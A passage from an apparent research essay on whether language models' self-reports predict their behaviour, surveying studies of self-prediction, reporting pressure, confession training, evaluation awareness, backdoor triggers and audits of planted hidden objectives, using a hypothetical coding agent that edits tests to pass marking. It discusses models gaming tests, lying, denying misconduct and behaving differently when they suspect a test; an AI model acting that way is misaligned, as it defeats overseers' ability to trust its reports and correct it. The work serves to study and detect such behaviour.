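A fairer comparison takes one model's answers about itself at a time and correlates them with the behaviour of every model in the study, as Blandfort and Pawar did. If the answers came from self-knowledge, they should fit the answering model best. They correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with the behaviour of others, a self-advantage of only 0.02. In preliminary data, models given records of past behaviour were no better at predicting themselves than at predicting other models. Those that read their own record predicted their behaviour in the remaining conditions at 0.24, and those that read another model's record predicted that model's behaviour at 0.25.

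A small self-advantage matters only if the models behave differently enough for self-knowledge to help. The researchers estimated the share of measurable variation that is specific to a model as

1 − (r/c)²,

where r is the correlation between its behaviour and the average of the others, and c is the noise ceiling. This share was only about 0.04 for factual accuracy, because all the models find the same subjects hard. It was about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules and 0.69 for handing customers over to a human.

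On these two airline measures, the models predicted better when asked about themselves (0.11 and 0.22) than when asked about AI agents in general (−0.09 and 0.02). We would expect self-knowledge to produce such a gap. But other models' averaged answers did about as well (0.24 and 0.21), and each model's correlation comes from only seven conditions. The models also saw only the start of each customer conversation, so their forecasts may have been poor because a long exchange is hard to predict.

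There is some other evidence of information specific to a model. After the researchers controlled for how the other models behaved, a model's answers about the exact items still helped slightly to predict its behavior, with a partial correlation of 0.12. They also asked models to predict the factual accuracy of a different, named model. Their predictions matched the answering model's own accuracy (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). Apparently, a model automatically starts to work out a question it is shown, and the result affects its forecast even when the forecast is about another model.

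A model might answer the generic question by working out its own response, in which case equal scores for the two questions wouldn't show that it lacks self-knowledge. But such answers should fit the model's own behaviour clearly better than they fit other models' behaviour, and the advantage was small for both questions.

Larger models didn't clearly do better. On the four evaluations where the two groups could be compared, the frontier models' plain self-reports scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models'. The interval, from −0.12 to +0.17, doesn't rule out a modest improvement.

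### Why training on a behavioural record moves the target

A developer could try to teach a model about itself by *fine-tuning* it (training it further) on a record of its own behaviour. But the record describes the model as it was before this training. Suppose the coding agent edits 60% of tests, and the company trains it to answer "60%". If the training lowers the rate to 40%, the agent's answer is now wrong. Training it on "40%" may change the rate again.

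Blandfort and Pawar did this with four models, using yes-or-no questions about many kinds of behaviour. The models learned to predict how far their answers leaned towards "yes". After training, Qwen2.5-72B's forecasts correlated at 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour. Gemma 4 31B barely changed, so its forecasts matched its old and new behaviour about equally well. Llama 3.3 70B changed most, and its forecasts correlated at 0.74 with its old behaviour and 0.93 with its new behaviour. This shows that a model's forecasts can also change with its behaviour.

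A model's self-reports may score better after training for reasons other than better self-knowledge. Gemma's plain self-reports about demographic bias improved by 0.41, but the average behaviour of other models, which excludes Gemma, also became a better predictor of Gemma's behaviour, by 0.12. Training had made Gemma more typical, so a generic answer fitted it better. The rest of the gain may reflect better self-knowledge, but such gains didn't carry over consistently to other behaviours.

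### Predicting a single answer

Models do better when they have to predict one short answer. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models questions like "If you had to continue this sentence, what would the second character of your output be?" They trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new kinds of task, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. More data wouldn't have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

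They then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On new prompts where its answers had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had only memorised facts about itself, its predictions should have kept matching the old behaviour.

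Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its answer and then identifies the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models couldn't predict the tone of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character, since such answers are probably too long to simulate in one step. It would also explain why the ability is of limited use to the company, which can run the agent on a single prompt instead.

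Llama no longer had an advantage in predicting itself on the task closest to an aim, which was to predict whether Llama would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. Training can evidently teach a model to predict such behaviour in itself, but it can teach another model to predict it just as well.

When Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy in predicting single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its rates of behaviour barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest that a model's next answer is already present in its activations as it reads the prompt, so training only has to connect the model's prediction to it. A rate across many situations isn't present in any single run of the model.

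They offer this as a hypothesis, but it can't be the full explanation. Atkinson and colleagues trained models to choose hotels for invented characters, and the models came to report the weights behind hundreds of choices without being trained to report anything. An aim may be easier to report than a rate because it is an internal state that is active in many situations.

### A control for similarity

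GPT-4o may also have predicted Llama badly because the two models are very different. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compares 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including some that are almost the same and differ only in the random seed used to start training.

One of the experiments tested grammar. For two sentences S₁ and S₂ that differ in a single feature, a model's own preference is

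log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

where P is the probability that the model gives to the sentence. Song and colleagues also asked each model which sentence was better English. If a model can consult its own probabilities, its answers should follow them more closely than they follow those of a near-twin.

The more alike two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities, but there was no extra match when both came from the same model. The models usually picked the grammatical sentence, so they did understand the questions. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, also gave no evidence that the models had special access to their own probabilities.

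This is consistent with the findings of Binder and colleagues, whose models also predicted themselves poorly before they had special training. Song and colleagues tested models without such training, and the company's agent presumably hasn't had it either.

The control can also be too strict. If a near-twin of the coding agent has the same aims and both models report them accurately, each model's report will predict the other's choices as well as its own, so there will be no self-advantage. The company should therefore compare its agent with a model that is similar in most ways but behaves differently in the settings that matter, such as a version trained without automatic marking.

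An agent can correctly predict that it would edit a test and still be wrong when it says it aims for correct code. The company should ask the agent for both its prediction and its aim, and check whether they agree. Suppose the agent correctly predicts that it will edit a sound test for a careless reader, but still says it aims for correct code. Then some information about its behaviour reaches its answers, but its general account of itself doesn't use that information. This would suggest that the account is borrowed, rather than that the agent has no access to information about its own behaviour.

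### Reports that influence what they predict

All of these comparisons keep the report and the behaviour in separate conversations. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) show why in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as whether the model meant to turn cards carefully in the coming game, and then gave them the task either in the same conversation or in a new one. The correlations below compare runs of the same model under different settings and instructions.

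| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The average correlation within the same conversation, excluding implicit bias, was 0.40, about the same as the correlation between people's intentions and their actions. Big Five questionnaires predicted almost nothing even under these conditions, so part of the gap that Han and colleagues found in 2025 may come from asking about broad traits. But when the task came in a new conversation, only two models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still had a reliably positive correlation overall.

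In the sycophancy test, the models' reports were fairly similar whether or not the task followed in the same conversation (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour with the questions in view was unrelated to their behaviour without them (−0.02). The questions described a way of behaving, and seeing them changed how the models then behaved. A report can therefore predict an action even if the model has no knowledge of its aim. The company might use this effect to steer its agent by asking it to state a good intention before each task, but that wouldn't show how the agent acts when it isn't asked.

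In the implicit bias task, a model gave more stereotyped answers in runs where it reported a stronger intention to avoid bias. This relationship held across conversations, so someone who knew about it could predict the model's behaviour by assuming the opposite of what it reported.

The honesty result is the best candidate for a report that reflects something stable in the model. Kocielnik and colleagues compared the reports with behaviour, but not with answers about AI assistants in general. Those answers might have risen and fallen in the same way under the same settings and instructions.

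### Preferences that predict advice

Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found a stronger link in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026). They asked five frontier models which of two possible donation recipients they preferred, for every pair from a list of 72. In separate queries, they had the models advise a user on where to donate. The rankings from the two tasks correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. Models also refused to advise more often when the pair included recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

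For three of the models, claims that an AI must stay neutral made up 27–30% of refusals about the least preferred quarter of recipients, but only 1–2% for the most preferred quarter. Neutrality doesn't explain a model's behaviour if the model cites it mostly for causes it ranks low. The model's ranking, which the stated reason leaves out, predicts when it will give that reason.

The preferences predicted much less when the models had to perform tasks. In a reading test, the models were told that correct answers would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear effect. On longer tasks that required tools, Slama and colleagues found no effect in any model. This agrees with Zhou and Ackerman's finding that promises of preferred outcomes didn't improve models' essays.

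This would be a case of several aims only if another aim governed the work, and neither study identifies one. The models may simply do their work about equally well for everybody.

These results also lack the generic comparison. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, which reports a similar experiment with competitions, describes preferences as mostly similar across models. If that is true of donations, another model's ranking would predict a model's advice nearly as well as its own ranking does. The correlation of 0.94 or more would then show that the preferences are consistent, but not that any model has special knowledge of itself.

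### How many aims can a generic report hide?

A generic report, one that would fit any assistant, is evidence that a model doesn't know its aims, or at least that any such knowledge doesn't affect its answers. But a model hiding its aim might also give a generic report, and Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that they can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

Whatever the cause, we can't tell from the report how many aims there are. An agent can say "I aim for correct code" whether it has one aim or two, and can have taken the sentence from the same public text in either case. To count aims, the company has to compare outsiders' forecasts based on one aim with outsiders' forecasts based on two.

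An outsider can sometimes use a single aim to predict a model's choices when the model's own account fails to predict them, as Yamin and colleagues did with the costs behind medical decisions. We would expect this pattern from a misdescribed single motive, but the result covers only one kind of decision. The same costs would have to predict choices in other settings before we could call them an aim.

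An outsider who can predict a model's choices from its activations has not necessarily found a single aim. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes a *probe*, a simple formula that predicts from a model's activations which of two tasks it will choose. MATS, a research fellowship, reports that a probe trained on the ordinary assistant also predicted the choices of an evil character played by the same model, even though the character's preferences tended to be the opposite of the assistant's. The internal variable behind both predictions seems to represent "the option I favour now", which can serve any aim. To test for a single aim, the outsider has to state what the model will favour before the model meets the new task.

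The careless reader allows such a forecast. Suppose the single-aim hypothesis predicts that the agent will edit a sound test 75% of the time, the two-aim hypothesis predicts 5%, and the agent edits in 2 of 10 tasks. The result is then

(0.05/0.75)² × (0.95/0.25)⁸ ≈ 193

times as likely under two aims as under one. That ratio takes both percentages as exact, though, and the observed 20% is well above what the two-aim hypothesis predicts, so the company should again check how careful the agent thinks this reader is.

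## Does the disagreement persist when reporting pressure is removed?

An agent that predicts its own behavior badly may not know how it will behave, or it may have something to lose by telling the truth. The company can try to find out which by making it less risky for the agent to answer candidly while keeping the tasks the same. *Reporting pressure* is any influence on a report other than the state it describes, such as training to sound harmless or the belief that a bad answer will lead to retraining.

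If the agent's answers move toward its conduct when the company removes the pressure, the pressure was distorting them and the agent had at least some of the information. If the answers stay the same, the agent may have a single aim that it can't access, it may have two aims, one of which "I aim for correct code" describes truthfully, or the company may have failed to remove the pressure. This test can't distinguish between those explanations. Asking about each setting separately helps, because an agent with two aims and access to both could say that it edits tests when a program marks the work, whereas an agent without access could only guess.

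A rise in admissions doesn't by itself show that the answers have become more truthful. Suppose the agent edits tests in 88% of tasks marked by a program and 5% of tasks read by a person (invented figures), and the company asks it how often it edits tests in each kind.

| | Program-marked | Human-read | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent does | 88% | 5% | 83 points |
| Its answer to a blunt question | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
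| Its answer to a forgiving question | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| Its answer after a promise of no consequences | 80% | 10% | 70 points |

The forgiving question gets the agent to admit to a lot of editing, but its answers reveal no more about where it edits than its flat denials did. Only the promise produces answers that match the agent's behavior.

### How researchers get people to admit things

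In the *bogus pipeline* method, psychologists tell participants that a machine can detect lies, although it can't. *Unraveling honest responding* (Zaal, Ongena and colleagues, 2026) describes one version in which an experimenter taped sensors to people's cheeks and wrists and pretended to calibrate them. The method assumes that people would rather admit something embarrassing than get caught lying about it. *Twenty years of bogus pipeline research* (Roese and Jamieson, 1993) combined 31 studies and found a reliable effect in the expected direction. The effect was larger when participants had to guess what the machine would show.

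The *list experiment* offers privacy instead of a threat. Some people see four harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. Others see the same four plus a sensitive one. The share who agree with the sensitive statement is then

average count with the sensitive statement − average count without it.

In a list experiment, respondents report only how many statements on a list they agree with. If the average is 2.5 when the list includes the sensitive statement and 2.1 when it doesn't, about 40% agree with that statement. This keeps individual answers private, but it produces roughly 14 times as much statistical noise as a direct question. It also gives only a figure for the whole group, which matters less for a language model because the group can consist of many runs of the same model.

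*Randomised response* uses chance to hide whether any one person's answer is truthful. Each person secretly draws a card marked "say yes", "say no" or "answer truthfully" and follows it. If 20% of the cards are marked "say yes", 20% "say no" and 60% "answer truthfully", the share of yes answers is 0.2 + 0.6π, where π is the share of people whose truthful answer is yes. So if 38% say yes, π is 30%.

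Zaal and colleagues reviewed 121 experiments, published between 2017 and 2021, that tried methods for reducing flattering answers. Here is how those methods and three others did.

| Method | Experiments | Worked | Mixed or unclear | Didn't work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgiving wording | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| List experiment | 29 | 15 | 8 | 6 |
| Randomised response and its variants | 19 | 8 | 1 | 10 |
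| Asking about other people | 13 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Bogus pipeline | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| More anonymity | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Randomised response did better than the table suggests, because eight of its ten failures come from one paper whose researchers were looking for conditions in which it would fail. Forgiving wording worked in all 18 experiments, but these come from only four papers, one of which reported 12. In one experiment during a pandemic lockdown, the researchers first remarked that some people had carried on with various activities, then asked about meeting friends and offered "only when necessary" as an answer. Someone who had visited a friend once to deliver medicine might choose that answer but say no to the plain question, answering honestly both times.

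Zaal and colleagues warn against treating a higher rate of admission as a more truthful one, as researchers often do. Of nine experiments with a variant of randomised response that needs no cards, only two compared the answers with a known true rate. People can also admit to things they haven't done. Johnson (2014), in *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys*, mentions a survey in which 4% of high school students said they had used a drug that doesn't exist. The coding company could run a similar check by asking about tasks in which it had locked the test files, so that any admission of editing them would be false.

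The company could also adapt the bogus pipeline by telling the agent that researchers can read its activations. But a model may take this as a hint that the researchers expect to find something, and confess to please them. The locked files would also help detect this, since an agent that confesses only to please should confess to editing those too.

### Denials that a hair sample contradicts

Petróczi, Aidman and colleagues (2010), in *Virtue or Pretense?*, asked 82 athletes whether they had ever used banned performance-enhancing substances and, as an independent check, tested their hair for traces from roughly the last three months. Twelve athletes admitted to some use. The hair tests confirmed recent use of steroids or the blood-boosting hormone EPO in ten athletes, none of whom had admitted anything. The researchers note that people denied using drugs even though they knew their hair would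 be tested.

The researchers then compared 14 of the athletes more closely. Four had admitted use, and six of the ten who denied it had tested positive. The athletes answered questions about doping and took an *implicit association test*, which measures how quickly people sort words when doping words are grouped with good words rather than bad ones. Higher scores on this test and on the attitude questionnaire mean a more favourable view of doping.

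| Group | Athletes | Stated attitude | Implicit attitude (milliseconds) | Pressure to dope | Estimate of doping by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denied use, clean hair | 4 | 29.0 | −256 | 2.5 | 32.5 |
| Denied use, positive hair | 4 | 28.5 | 27 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Denied doping and recreational drugs, positive for both | 2 | 34.0 | −18 | 0 | 20.0 |
| Admitted use, clean hair | 4 | 47.3 | −141 | 37.5 | 52.5 |

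The six athletes whose denials were false reported no pressure to dope, and on average they gave lower estimates of doping by others than the clean athletes did. Four of them disapproved of doping about as strongly as the clean athletes, while the two who had denied both kinds of drug disapproved somewhat less. All six differed most from the clean athletes on the timed test, where people have less control over their answers.

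This result is only suggestive because the groups had just four and two people. The gap of 283 milliseconds between the clean athletes and the first group of deniers is about 2.8 standard errors. The timed test may also reflect how familiar drug users are with doping words, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that someone secretly likes the drugs.

The company's logs can serve the same purpose as the hair sample, but a denial they contradict is weaker evidence of concealment when it comes from an agent. An athlete who took steroids last month presumably remembers doing so. An agent asked in a new conversation has no memory of the test it edited, so it may deny the edit without concealing anything. The company should therefore also ask in the same conversation, while the altered 16 is still in the agent's context. Lack of memory would then be a poor explanation for a denial. If the agent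 admits the edit but says it made it for the sake of correct code, its motive is still an open question.

### Changing the answer options

Changing the form of a question can also widen or narrow the gap. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values in the abstract, such as privacy and truthfulness, and then to choose actions in 3,000 written dilemmas. They used each set of choices to rank the same 16 values and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

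When the models had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, agreement between the two sets of answers varied widely. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2. When the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, agreement rose for most of them, and Llama's correlation reached about 0.7. But when they could give the same neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below.

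The match between Llama's stated preferences and its choices rose from 0.2 to 0.7 when the researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings. Comparisons on which the model had no firm view no longer counted, and the firm preferences that remained matched its choices better. The rise need not mean that Llama became more honest about its values, because the researchers hadn't promised it anything or made any answer safer. In the dilemmas, so many answers were neutral that leaving them out left little to rank. Some versions of Mistral's 8B model gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas.

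The coding company should therefore keep the wording and the answer options fixed when it tests the effect of pressure. If it offers immunity and a "depends" option together, it won't know which one changed the answers.

Leaving out neutral answers is a reasonable way to get a ranking, but it suits our question poorly. A model with two aims, each active in some settings, should answer "depends" when asked which it prefers. A model that aims to avoid trouble might give the same answer. The company could ask what it depends on. If the agent replies that it depends on who marks the work, and its editing does vary with the marker, the neutral answer was informative. If it names something that doesn't affect its conduct, it was probably evading the question or guessing.

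### Giving a model somewhere to hide

Blandfort and Pawar also found a flattering bias when they compared models' forecasts about themselves with the same models' forecasts about AI agents in general. The table gives the average error for six harmful behaviours in percentage points. A minus sign means the forecast was too low.

| Behaviour | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
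|---|---|---|
| Uses a forbidden tool | −42 | −35 |
| Lies under pressure | −34 | −19 |
| Blackmails, leaks secrets or lets someone die | −33 | −17 |
| Breaks an airline's rules | −12 | −5 |
| Gives up a correct answer | −8 | +5 |
| Picks a wrong answer for points | −2 | +31 |

Forecasts about the model itself were 15 points lower on average, with a confidence interval of 11 to 19. When the models saw the exact test items, the difference was 9 points. The models rated their own factual accuracy 7 points higher than that of AI agents in general, so they weren't just giving low numbers whenever a question was about them. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after they saw the test results, so it is exploratory.

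A higher forecast isn't always more accurate. When the models forecast how often they would pick a wrong answer to earn points, they were nearly right on average, but their forecasts for AI agents in general were far too high. Treating the general forecast as the honest version of the personal one would have increased the error.

Pressure may not be the main cause of the difference. "Would you lie?" can sound like a request for a commitment, while "how often would an AI agent lie?" asks for an estimate. In a follow-up with six of the models, 72% of answers about the model itself were exactly zero. The figure dropped to 49% when only the subject of the question changed. The models tended to state a policy when the question was about themselves and to estimate a frequency when it was about others. A model might do this without being concerned about the consequences of its answer.

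Blandfort and Pawar also tried to make it easier for the models to admit to their behaviour. They ran a list experiment on the six smaller models and four kinds of behaviour, repeating each list many times. If the models had known how they behaved but been unwilling to say so, the rates calculated from the lists should have correlated with their actual behaviour. The average correlation was 0.00, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.10. Promising anonymity didn't reduce the denials. Randomised response helped with one model on one behaviour, but the information came from how often the model took the escape that the method allowed, not from open admissions.

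Forgiving wording worked well with people but was just as disappointing with models. The researchers rewrote questions in slang and added that models do this all the time. When asked this way about forbidden tools, Llama 4 Maverick admitted to misuse in 9 of 23 conditions, and its answers correlated with its behaviour at about 0.47. The other models tested gave flat denials or noise. Across the variants, pushing models to give more answers above zero made the forecasts less accurate.

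These failures make it less likely that the models withheld accurate forecasts for fear of exposure. They are weaker evidence against other kinds of pressure, because a list experiment works only if the respondent cares whether anyone can trace the answer. If training has made "I would never do that" a model's usual reply, the model will give it whether or not anyone can trace it.

Some evidence suggests that how bad a behaviour sounds affects the answers. When the researchers described one of the evaluations more exactly, as choosing a wrong answer to gain points, Gemini's average forecast for itself fell from 75% to zero and DeepSeek's from 44% to 8%. More information should have made forecasting easier. For the coding agent, "Would you bring the test into line with the code?" and "Would you falsify the test?" may describe the same edit and get very different answers, so the company should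 try both.

### Screening for answers that are too good or too bad

Clinical psychologists expect some people to hide their problems and others to exaggerate them, so several of their questionnaires include *validity scales*, sets of items that detect these patterns. Psychologists check these scales before interpreting anything else. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) adapts the idea to 20 language models. The models answered 524 questions and, after each answer, chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it.

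A model that keeps nearly all its wrong answers is under-reporting its mistakes, and one that withdraws many correct answers is over-reporting them. Another index is

share of correct answers withdrawn − share of wrong answers withdrawn.

Keeping an answer should correlate positively with its being correct, because a model that has any information about its own accuracy will withdraw wrong answers more often than right ones. Four models failed the screening. Among them, Qwen 80B Think kept 97.4% of its wrong answers, and DeepSeek-R1 mostly withdrew the answers it had got right, giving a correlation of −0.80. Among the 16 models that passed, the average correlation was a modest 0.18.

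Passing the screening is only weak evidence that a model's choices are informative. Cacioli also ran it on simulated models, and one that kept 80% of its answers at random passed. Catching such a model requires a further check of whether its choices follow correctness from one question to the next.

The scales concern confidence in answers, which can be checked against an answer key. No such key exists for aims, but the company's logs show when the agent edited a test. The company can calculate how often the agent denies editing in the kinds of task where it does edit, and how often it admits to editing in the kinds where it doesn't. Removing pressure should lower the rate of false denials without raising the rate of false admissions. The company needs both figures, because one may be a poor predictor of the other. Across Cacioli's 20 models, the main measures of under-reporting and over-reporting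 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.10.

### Training a model to be candid

If the pressure on reports comes from training, removing it may take more training. OpenAI tried this in 2025 with a method it calls *confessions*. After GPT-5 Thinking gives its main answer, it receives another request to report where it fell short of its instructions. In training, the confession is rewarded only for honesty, and its content does not affect the reward for the main answer. If a coding agent trained this way edited a test to make its code pass, it would keep the reward for passing and earn more by reporting the edit.

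OpenAI reported that the model often confessed to misconduct that its main answer had hidden or left out, and that training improved its honesty modestly. So pressure was at least part of the reason for the omissions. But the model could still read the answer it was reporting on, which made the task easier than reporting on an aim. For example, it could admit that it had changed 17 to 16 just by looking back at its work.

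Also in 2025, Anthropic compared several honesty techniques on models that lie in known ways. The most successful included prompts that encourage honesty and training on general examples that discourage deception. General training is particularly useful here. If the company trained its agent to be candid about medical advice and history essays, and the agent then began to admit to editing tests, it couldn't have learned from the training examples that it edits tests.

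The main objection to all such training is that it may add an aim instead of revealing one. An agent rewarded for confessions that look honest may come to want to produce them. It would then say "I wanted the marks" because judges like such answers, and this would be no better as evidence of its motives than "I aim for correct code" was before the training. The confession might still happen to be true, as generic self-descriptions sometimes are.

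The warning seems right, but the company can test for the problem. It could set up tasks in which an innocent act looks guilty. Suppose the agent changes an expected value from 17 to 16 because a user has shown that 16 is correct, and the change also raises its mark. An agent that reports its motives accurately should sometimes say it acted on the user's evidence, even if a judge would find a confession more convincing. An agent that wants to look candid will probably confess here too that it was trying to raise its mark. The company would first have to establish the motive from behaviour, for instance by checking that the agent makes the same change when its mark doesn't depend on it.

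Candour training can also change the behaviour that the reports describe. Blandfort and Pawar found a similar effect when they trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. Suppose an agent edited 60% of tests before training and admitted to none, but now edits 20% and admits to editing 20%. The reported rate now matches the actual rate, but we can't conclude that the agent knew about the earlier 60%. The company should save a copy of the agent from before the training and compare the trained agent's reports with the behaviour of both versions. If the reports describe the old version well in settings not covered in training, the agent probably had the information before the training. If they describe only the new version, the training may have created both the aim and the report of it.

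### When the agent suspects a test

Promising an agent that there will be no consequences does little if the agent thinks the promise is part of a test, and it may not say that it thinks so. In 2026 Anthropic looked for such suspicions in Claude Opus 4.6 using a program that turns a model's activations into ordinary sentences. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that in many of the evaluations the activations showed signs that the model thought it was being tested, though its written reasoning seldom mentioned the possibility. An agent's not writing about any suspicion is therefore poor evidence that the pressure has gone.

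The sentences also need some caution because they get the general topic right about 64% of the time and often invent details. A sentence about a test might show only that the text resembles a test, not that the resemblance affected what the model did.

Suspicion can affect what a model does, though. The Decoder also describes research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, in which the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. When they removed remarks about being tested, the models took more covert actions, and when they added such remarks, the models took fewer. So suspicion can make a gap close for the wrong reason. Suppose the agent always denies editing tests, edits 60% of them when it suspects nothing and edits 10% when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in a fifth of the runs, the company will measure a rate of

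0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%.

If a new set of questions makes the model suspicious in four-fifths of the runs, the rate of the conduct it denies falls to 20%. The gap between its denials and its conduct shrinks by 30 points, although its answers are just as false as before.

To guard against this, the company can measure conduct and reports separately, so that the agent is never asked a reassuring question about its aims just before a task. It can measure conduct from records of real work, which contain no invented scenario for the agent to recognise. It can collect reports through a request that is part of the job, such as asking for a handover note that lists every changed test and the reason for each change. A colleague will read the note, which creates some pressure, but the agent has less reason to treat it as an assessment of its character.

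## Do the tests give the right answer when the aims are known?

All four tests can mislead. To find out how often, the company needs to run them on models whose aims are known, because nobody knows the aims of its own agent. Researchers build such models by fine-tuning an existing one until it behaves in a chosen way, and they often call the result a *model organism*.

With enough of these models, we can measure two error rates. A *false split* is a verdict of several aims for a model that has one, and a *false merge* is a verdict of one aim for a model that has several. Suppose a test always gives a verdict, with false splits for 10% of single-aim models and false merges for 30% of the others. A verdict of "several" is then 0.7/0.1 = 7 times as likely for a model with several aims as for a model with one. A verdict of "one" is only 0.9/0.3 = 3 times as likely for a model with one aim as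 for a model with several.

Estimating these rates requires testing many models. A test with a false-split rate of 14% would still classify 20 single-aim models in a row correctly about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

### How known aims exposed a faulty test

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested a method for detecting models that try to satisfy whatever program grades their work. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. They then changed each version's beliefs by training it on thousands of invented documents, some of which claimed that the grader gave higher marks to list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) than to loops.

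The researchers first changed the models' beliefs about one party at a time. The models' coding style shifted by roughly the same amount whichever party the documents described, so the method couldn't tell the three versions apart. The models' written reasoning showed why. After training on documents saying that EU law required comprehensions, the version built to please the leadership concluded that the leadership must support EU law. If the researchers had tried this on a model with unknown aims, they could easily have mistaken the shift for a wish to obey the law.

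They then set two parties against each other and measured

gap = R(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − R(users want f, grader wants the opposite),

where R is the share of programs written in style f. On short Python tasks, each version now consistently sided with the party it had learned to please.

The company could adapt this method to change the agent's beliefs about marks without putting a suspicious notice in the prompt. But each of the three versions had a single planted aim, so the check didn't test for false merges. Højmark and colleagues note that a model may try to please graders in some kinds of task and users in others, and they limit their claims to the tasks they tested.

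### Models that describe what researchers planted

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky or cautious choices. The models could then report which kind they favoured, although the training examples never described the choices as risky or cautious. Betley and colleagues also trained models to follow different policies for different characters, and to follow some policies only when a trigger was present. The models could report some of these policies too.

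Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, measured such reports in finer detail, using the design that Atkinson and colleagues later used to look inside models. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each of 100 characters with random preference weights. For instance, Macbeth chose between condos, and Thor chose between refrigerators. The weights behind the models' later choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87, so the training had largely instilled the intended preferences.

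The weights that the models reported in separate conversations correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which hadn't learned the characters' preferences, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge about condos helped little. Training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75.

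A model that weighs attributes one way as Macbeth and another way as Thor is a rough example of several aims being planted and correctly described. The example is only rough because each character made one kind of decision, so nobody could tell whether Macbeth's preferences affected other decisions, as an aim would have to, or only his choice of condo.

Models seem worse at reporting what makes them switch. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) studied models with backdoors, which are behaviours that a hidden trigger in the prompt sets off. After supervised fine-tuning, the models could almost never name their triggers, scoring at most 0.008 on a measure where naming them reliably scores 1. Reinforcement learning that rewarded them for proposing working triggers raised the scores to between 0.54 and 1. The models may have found some triggers by trial and error, so the gain isn't clearly self-knowledge.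 The coding agent could likewise report that it sometimes aims for marks and sometimes for correct code, without being able to report that the switch depends on who marks the work.

### Models that describe it wrongly

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each model followed a rule that used between one and four of the facts. A third of the models learned to give the true rule as their reason, a third learned to give a false rule about unrelated facts, and the rest learned no explanation. A separate language model then saw ten decisions by one of these models, with or without the explanations, and predicted others.

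| What the models learned to say | Accuracy from decisions alone | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 73.0% | 81.8% |
| A false rule | 75.0% | 73.1% |
| Nothing | 75.0% | 76.4% |

This comes close to testing whether reports predict choices. True explanations clearly raised accuracy, but false ones lowered it by only about two points, which is within the margin of error even with 240 models in each group. With a single agent, the company would struggle to tell a false report from an empty one. A rule about cars is also much narrower than an aim.

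The best-known model that denies its planted aim is the score-exploiting one that Marks and colleagues described in 2025. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found that model's hidden objective, and extends the approach to 56 models. Most of its results come from versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or hard-coding answers to impossible programming problems. An automated investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, which had the model continue many pieces of raw text instead of answering as an assistant.

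We can't turn these figures into error rates, because every model had something to find and the investigator could guess wrongly nine times without penalty. False alarms seem to be a danger, because steering the models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%.

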